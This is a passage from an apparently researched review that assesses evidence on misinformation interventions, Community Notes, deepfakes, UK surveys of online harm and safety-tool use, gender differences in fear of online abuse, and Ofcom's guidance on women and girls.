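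The 2022 review also overstated the evidence when it credited a YouTube field study of 22,632 people with improving the quality of what viewers shared. That study asked viewers to identify manipulation techniques and did not observe their sharing. In *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025) tested adverts on Twitter/X and found no meaningful change in what people posted. But only about 7.5% of the targeted users saw an advert, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. Inoculation videos can teach people to spot a technique, and the Instagram advert led a few more of them to seek information, but none of these studies shows that the videos improve what people share on real platforms.

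Media literacy interventions may also make people more suspicious in general. *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism* reports that an intervention made US adults more sceptical of both accurate and inaccurate cancer news, so the review's recommendation to measure responses to both was right.

### Prompts, labels and context notes

Accuracy prompts have held up fairly well. In *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines*, researchers who disagreed about whether the prompts work for US conservatives jointly analysed 21 studies with 27,828 participants. In all 70 versions of the analysis, the prompts improved the quality of what Republicans and conservatives chose to share.

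Fact-check labels appear to affect belief, but their effect on sharing is less certain. In *From TikTok to Telegram*, Hartwig, Biselli and colleagues (2026) showed 1,004 US participants nine false and nine accurate posts in simulated versions of three platforms. Fact-checks made people rate false posts as less accurate, and user-written notes had a weaker effect. None of the five interventions tested, including accuracy prompts, significantly reduced intentions to share. The experiment had only about 33 people in each of 30 groups, so it could have missed small changes that the much larger studies of accuracy prompts could detect.

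Hartwig and colleagues also tested a system that made mistakes. It failed to flag three false posts, a third of the misinformation, and put warnings on two accurate ones, so a quarter of its warnings were wrong. With these errors, the interventions no longer had a significant effect on accuracy ratings. The football abuse classifier's error rates are likely to be similar. The tasks differ, but the result is a serious problem for any plan to expand labelling with imperfect software.

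The review discussed user-written notes under their original name, Birdwatch, and reported Twitter's claim that people were 15% to 35% less likely to engage with a tweet if they saw a note on it. The system, now called Community Notes, launched globally the month the review appeared, according to *Supply vs. Demand in Community-Based Fact-Checking on Social Media* (2026). Meta has since introduced a similar system, and YouTube and TikTok are testing their own.

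One concern in the review was that Birdwatch's volunteers were highly polarised. To address this, X displays a note only when contributors who have previously disagreed rate it as helpful. This process is slow, and only around 11.5% of proposed notes reach the required consensus, according to research cited in *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026). An earlier study cited in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that shares fall by about half once a note appears. Yet an analysis of the platform-wide rollout found no significant reduction in engagement, probably because notes came too late. Notes can therefore work well on the posts that receive them but do little about misinformation overall.

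Community notes also do not seem to change the behaviour of people who post misinformation. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) followed 19,854 accounts on X for four weeks before and after a correction. It compared users whose posts received a visible note with users whose similar posts had proposed notes that never appeared. The study detected no overall change in how much the corrected users posted or how much of it was misleading. The quarter of accounts with the most misleading content beforehand posted 10.2% more after their first correction. The hope in the review that crowds could make fact-checking cheaper and faster was reasonable, but notes need to be used alongside other measures.

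### AI-generated misinformation

Johansson and colleagues warned in 2022 that language models and deepfakes would make misinformation harder to tackle. They saw provenance cues as promising, though nobody had yet tested them at scale. The toolbox has no category for these cues. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development acknowledged that deepfakes would require new strategies. Most research on Community Notes has focused on text, according to *The Synthetic Media Shift*, so it offers limited guidance on synthetic images and video.

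Some interventions should carry over to AI-generated misinformation better than others. A doctor's rebuttal of the garlic claim addresses the claim itself, whether a person or a model made the video. A provenance cue could reveal that the doctor in the video never existed, but could not show whether the medical advice was true. Advice about spotting amateurish work has lost the most usefulness. The UK government's SHARE checklist, one of the campaigns in the review, told people to look for errors such as bad grammar, which AI-generated text rarely contains.

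## Surveying experiences of online harm and the use of safety tools

Platforms also give users tools to protect themselves, such as blocking and reporting, but these help only if people know about them and choose to use them. Johansson co-wrote four publications about the harm people in Britain encounter online and how they respond to it. The publications draw on three surveys that ran between November 2022 and June 2023. All three samples were designed to be nationally representative by age, gender or sex, and ethnicity.

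### How common is online harm?

Enock, Johansson and colleagues surveyed 4,012 adults in Great Britain in November and December 2022 for *Tracking experiences of online harms and attitudes towards online safety interventions* (2023). Johansson was the second of four authors. Most people answered online, and 253 answered by telephone. The questions on harm came at the end of a longer survey about AI, which the Turing ran with the Ada Lovelace Institute.

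Respondents first read that some people worry about harmful content on social media, such as hate speech, false information and bullying. They then said how often they had witnessed content they considered harmful, and how often they had received it directly, in a message or in a post that named them. Two thirds (66%) had witnessed it and 29% had received it. Among people aged 25 to 34, 87% had witnessed it, compared with 27% of those over 75. Younger people spend more time online, which may explain part of the gap.

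More Black respondents than White respondents said they had witnessed harmful content (76% compared with 65%). But the sample included only 90 Black people, so the 76% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

These figures depend on what each person considers harmful. A false headline and a death threat both count, and the survey cannot separate them. Counting abusive posts, as in the football study, avoids this problem but covers only one kind of harm on one platform.

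Enock and colleagues also asked what platforms and the government should do. Respondents could choose several answers:

- 79% wanted platforms to ban or suspend users who create harmful content.
- 73% wanted platforms to remove the content.
- 72% wanted the government to impose large fines on platforms that fail to deal with it.
- 66% supported legal proceedings against those platforms.

Fewer than 1% thought platforms should do nothing. Conservative and Labour voters gave similar answers. Young adults had seen the most harm but were less likely to support bans (69% of those aged 18 to 24, compared with 88% of those aged 65 to 74).

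The two measures for platforms that the public favoured most were the ones the Turing had worried about in its submission to Ofcom, because they could harm free speech. The survey question did not mention free speech or wrongful removals, so the results show that people want action but don't show how many mistakes they would accept to get it.

### Seven safety tools

The safety tools paper, *Understanding engagement with platform safety technology for reducing exposure to online harms* (Bright, Enock and colleagues, 2024), uses a different survey, of 1,067 UK adults, conducted in January 2023 through the survey company Qualtrics. Of these adults, 67% had seen harmful content, almost the same share as in the earlier survey, and 31% had received it directly.

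The team asked about seven tools in three groups. Two tools change what appears in a user's feed, and two control how others can respond to a user's posts or whether reactions such as likes are visible. People use the other three, called "post-hoc" tools, after a bad experience. The table shows the results, with the share of all respondents calculated from the paper's counts.

| Tool | Aware of it | Used it, among those aware | Used it, among all respondents | Satisfied with the outcome, among users |
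|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alter the feed | 54% | 81% | 44% | 30–35% |
| Deactivate feed personalisation | 31% | 81% | 25% | 30–35% |
| Limit who can respond | 64% | 72% | 46% | 50% |
| Hide reactions and replies | 44% | 69% | 31% | 30–35% |
| Unfollow | 91% | 87% | 79% | Over 60% |
| Block | 92% | 83% | 76% | Over 60% |
| Report | 86% | 62% | 53% | 18% |

Bright and colleagues report in their text that 40% of respondents were aware of deactivating the feed and 53% were aware of hiding reactions. Those figures appear to include people who answered "not sure".

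More than 80% of respondents had used at least one tool. The published version, *Understanding Engagement With Platform Safety Technology for Reducing Exposure to Online Harms* (Bright, Enock and colleagues, 2026), applies that figure only to people who were aware of the tools. It very probably holds for the whole sample too, since 79% of all respondents had used one particular tool, unfollowing. Counting unfollowing as safety behaviour is generous, however, because people also unfollow accounts that merely bore them.

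Reporting stands out for its low satisfaction, with only 18% of those who had used it always satisfied with the outcome. Unlike blocking, which takes effect at once, a report depends on the platform agreeing and acting. Some of the reported posts may have broken no rule, so the low figure does not show that platforms made the wrong decisions. But people who expect nothing to happen have little reason to report, which is a problem for moderation systems that rely on user reports.

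About 26% of respondents also said a platform had removed something they posted. Of these, 48% appealed, and 30% of those who appealed were satisfied with the result. The paper gives the number who had been through an appeal as 278, but that is about 26% of the sample, so it must be the number who had content removed. About 133 people appealed, and about 40 of them were satisfied.

### Who uses the tools?

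Bright and colleagues tested five hypotheses with logistic regression, a method that estimates how each factor relates to a yes-or-no outcome while holding the other factors constant. They ran one model for each tool, including only people who had heard of that tool.

| Who the team expected to use the tools more | Statistically significant increases in the odds of use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People more concerned about harm | Deactivate feed 31%, hide reactions 39%, block 18%, report 43% | Supported for four tools |
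| People who had witnessed harm | Alter feed 65%, unfollow 63%, block 78%, report 103% | Supported for four tools |
| People who had received harm directly | Alter feed 100%, hide reactions 113%, unfollow 89%, block 101%, report 144% | Supported for five tools |
| People with higher digital literacy | Unfollow 31%, block 18% | Partly supported |
| Women | Limit responses 43%, unfollow 40%, block 58%, report 38% | Supported for four tools |
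| Left-wing people | None; right-wing people had higher odds of hiding reactions (35%) and reporting (22%) | Not supported |

The team tested one hypothesis with two measures, witnessing harm and receiving it. The figures for concern, literacy and politics correspond to an increase of one standard deviation, a typical distance from the average. The result for women and unfollowing disappeared when the team reduced the influence of unusual responses.

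The paper describes these results as percentages "more likely", which makes them sound larger than they are. The regressions estimate odds, and if *p* is the probability that someone has used a tool, then:

odds = p / (1 − p)

If 80% of men who know about blocking have used it, their odds are 0.8/0.2, or 4. Raising the odds by 58% gives about 6.3, equivalent to a probability of 86%. In this example, women who are "58% more likely" to block would be only six percentage points ahead. The link between receiving harmful content and reporting is much stronger. If half of those who had never received harmful content had reported something, about 71% of those who had received it would have done so.

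Digital literacy may matter more than these results suggest. Respondents rated their confidence with simple tasks such as sending email, and averaged 78 out of 100. People who struggle with such tasks are also unlikely to take an online survey.

### Do people learn the hard way?

Bright and colleagues inferred from the results for past harm that people learn about online safety "the hard way", turning to the tools after a bad experience. The models controlled for age, education, gender, politics, digital literacy and concern about harm, so the link between past harm and tool use isn't just a result of, say, worried people both noticing more harm and using more tools.

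The models also controlled for time on social media, but only by whether someone spent more than an hour a day on it. This puts a person who spends six hours a day in the same category as one who spends 70 minutes, even though the first has many more chances to see harm and more reasons to block someone.

The larger problem is that the survey asked about past harm and past tool use at the same time, so it is impossible to tell from the answers which came first. Some people may also be quicker to consider a post harmful, and so both describe more harm in the survey and block more accounts. A link between seeing harmful posts and reporting them is almost inevitable, because people rarely report a post unless they object to it.

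The preventative tools are a better test because people can use them before anything goes wrong. People who had received harmful content were more likely to alter their feeds and hide reactions, but receiving it was not significantly linked to deactivating feed personalisation or limiting responses.

The models also cannot show whether experiencing harm teaches people about a tool, because they leave out people who have never heard of it. For example, an unpleasant message might lead someone to discover that they can limit responses. If harm makes people more concerned, and concern makes them use tools, holding concern constant also removes part of the effect of harm. Researchers would need to question the same people repeatedly to establish the order of events.

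Bright and colleagues recommended that platforms make preventative tools more visible and that media literacy courses teach people to use them. This is sensible even if the "hard way" explanation is wrong, because only 31% knew they could turn off feed personalisation. However, the high rate of use among those who knew is a poor guide to what others would do, since many may have learned about the tool while looking for it.

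### Women, men and fear

The two papers on gender use a third survey, which 1,992 UK adults completed in June 2023. *Understanding gender differences in experiences and concerns surrounding online harms* (Enock, Stevens and colleagues, 2024) reported preliminary results, and Stevens and colleagues published a longer analysis a month later. Since both papers draw on the same 1,010 women and 965 men, the second does not independently confirm the first. A version of the longer paper appeared in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2026. An online index lists that version's authors as Enock, Stevens and Sippy, though the list may be incomplete.

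The survey addressed the main weakness of the 2023 report by asking about 15 specific harms. Men were significantly more likely to have seen five of them in the past year, women were significantly more likely to have seen three, and there was no significant difference for the other seven. The next table gives the longer paper's percentages for women and then men. "Cyberflashing" means sending someone unwanted sexual images.

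| Harm | Seen in the past year | Received directly | Afraid of receiving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misogyny | 53.0 / 48.0 | 13.0 / 5.0 | 48.5 / 13.8 |
| Cyberflashing | 8.7 / 8.5 | 5.0 / 2.2 | 44.1 / 21.0 |
| Cyberstalking | 11.1 / 11.7 | 3.4 / 1.8 | 53.1 / 34.0 |
| Image-based sexual abuse | 8.4 / 8.5 | 1.6 / 0.7 | 48.8 / 29.0 |
| Hate speech | 56.9 / 62.3 | 10.9 / 15.8 | 42.1 / 25.1 |
| Trolling | 62.3 / 63.4 | 10.9 / 22.4 | 47.2 / 28.5 |
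| Threats of physical violence | 26.8 / 34.8 | 3.5 / 6.0 | 50.3 / 32.3 |

Women and men therefore had different experiences despite similar totals. Women received more misogyny, cyberflashing and cyberstalking, while men received more hate speech, trolling and physical threats. According to the abstract of the longer paper, women are also more often targets of image-based abuse, but that difference is based on roughly 16 women and 7 men and did not meet the team's own threshold for statistical significance.

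Women were more afraid than men of all 15 harms. The kinds of harm women receive may explain part of this difference, since sexual harassment can be especially threatening. But they cannot explain all of it, because women were also more afraid of trolling and physical threats, which men received more often.

The media were the most common source of fear for both women and men. Similar shares of women (30%) and men (29%) cited personal experience, but women more often cited the experience of a female friend (37%, compared with 27% of men) or a public figure (35%, compared with 26%). A woman who has never had a threatening message may reasonably be afraid after seeing what happened to a friend or a politician.

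Fear might also reduce women's exposure to abuse by leading them to take precautions. Women were more likely than men to have used each of the seven safety settings in this survey, most of which were different from those in the January study. For example, 89% of women and 81% of men had made an account private. If these precautions work, women would have received more abuse without them, and their fear would partly explain why their overall exposure was similar to men's. The survey cannot test this. Stevens and colleagues also acknowledged that women may be more comfortable than men admitting to fear.

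Online experiences also seemed to affect women more. Some 56% of women said something online had left them feeling sad or low, compared with 39% of men.

Some of Johansson's colleagues found the same pattern when they studied AI-generated content. In *Behind the Deepfake*, which Johansson did not co-write, Sippy, Enock and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,403 UK adults about deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video. On average, 15% reported exposure to harmful deepfakes, including fake pornography and scams. Men were more likely to report encountering deepfakes, but women were more afraid of them.

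Sippy and colleagues also included a useful check on memory that Johansson's surveys lacked. They asked about both real political deepfakes and invented ones that had never circulated. Anyone who remembered an invented example was mistaken or guessing, so the team could estimate true recall from the difference between the rates for real and invented examples.

### Who feels comfortable speaking online?

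The best-known result from the gender survey is that 23% of women were comfortable expressing political opinions online, compared with 40% of men. The gap was similar for challenging content they disagreed with (22% and 40%) and somewhat smaller for expressing other opinions (50% and 64%). Horizon's *The impact of online misogyny and sexism on participation and wellbeing* (2026), a university research report, cites the figures on political opinions as evidence that women are less willing to take part in public discussion online, though the survey measured comfort, not how often people posted.

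The short report did not test whether fear is the reason. Stevens and colleagues tested for a link between fear and comfort with 84 regressions, one for each pairing of 12 feared harms with seven activities, controlling for gender, age and internet use. People who feared trolling, for instance, had 39% lower odds of being comfortable expressing political opinions. At a 5% significance threshold, about four of the 84 tests would be expected to pass by chance if there were no real links, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single result.

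Respondents' own explanations support the idea that fear discourages speech. When asked how fear affected their behaviour, 59% of women and 41% of men said it made them less likely to share opinions. Similarly, 54% of women and 40% of men said it made them less likely to share photos, yet the same proportion of women and men (23%) were comfortable sharing photos of themselves. Women might be more comfortable than men with sharing photos if they were less afraid, or the gap in political speech may have other causes, such as differences in interest or confidence, which the models did not include.

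The survey had too few non-binary respondents for a meaningful comparison, and it excluded children. Stevens and colleagues recommended further work on how age and ethnicity affect the differences between women and men.

### Ofcom's guidance on women and girls

In November 2025, Ofcom (2025) published guidance on protecting women and girls, as the Online Safety Act required. The guidance sets out nine areas in which technology companies can do more. In *A safer life online for women and girls*, an open letter to the industry, Ofcom's chief executive, Dawes (2025), wrote that the digital world was "actively harming their participation". Johansson and colleagues had raised a similar concern about women's comfort in speaking. Ofcom's statement announcing the guidance does not mention the Turing surveys, and the shared concern is not evidence that the surveys influenced the guidance.

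The surveys are still relevant to several of the measures. The draft guidance included safer default settings, better user control and easier reporting, according to *A Safer Online for Women and Girls*, a summary by the cybersecurity company Bridewell. Safer defaults would protect people who do not know a setting exists, and many respondents to the January 2023 survey did not know about the preventative tools. They would also reduce the work women already do to protect themselves. Easier reporting would address only part of the dissatisfaction Bright and colleagues found, because users also want platforms to act on their reports. The draft had a separate area on taking appropriate action.

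SCL's *Ofcom issues final guidance on protecting women and girls online* (2025) describes the guidance as a voluntary code without statutory force, though Ofcom plans to report on how individual companies respond. The Independent reported that the charity Internet Matters wants the government to make the code statutory. Some of the harms in the survey already fall under firmer rules. In 2026 Ofcom updated its codes and risk guidance to cover cyberflashing as a priority offence, and confirmed measures to detect intimate images shared without consent.
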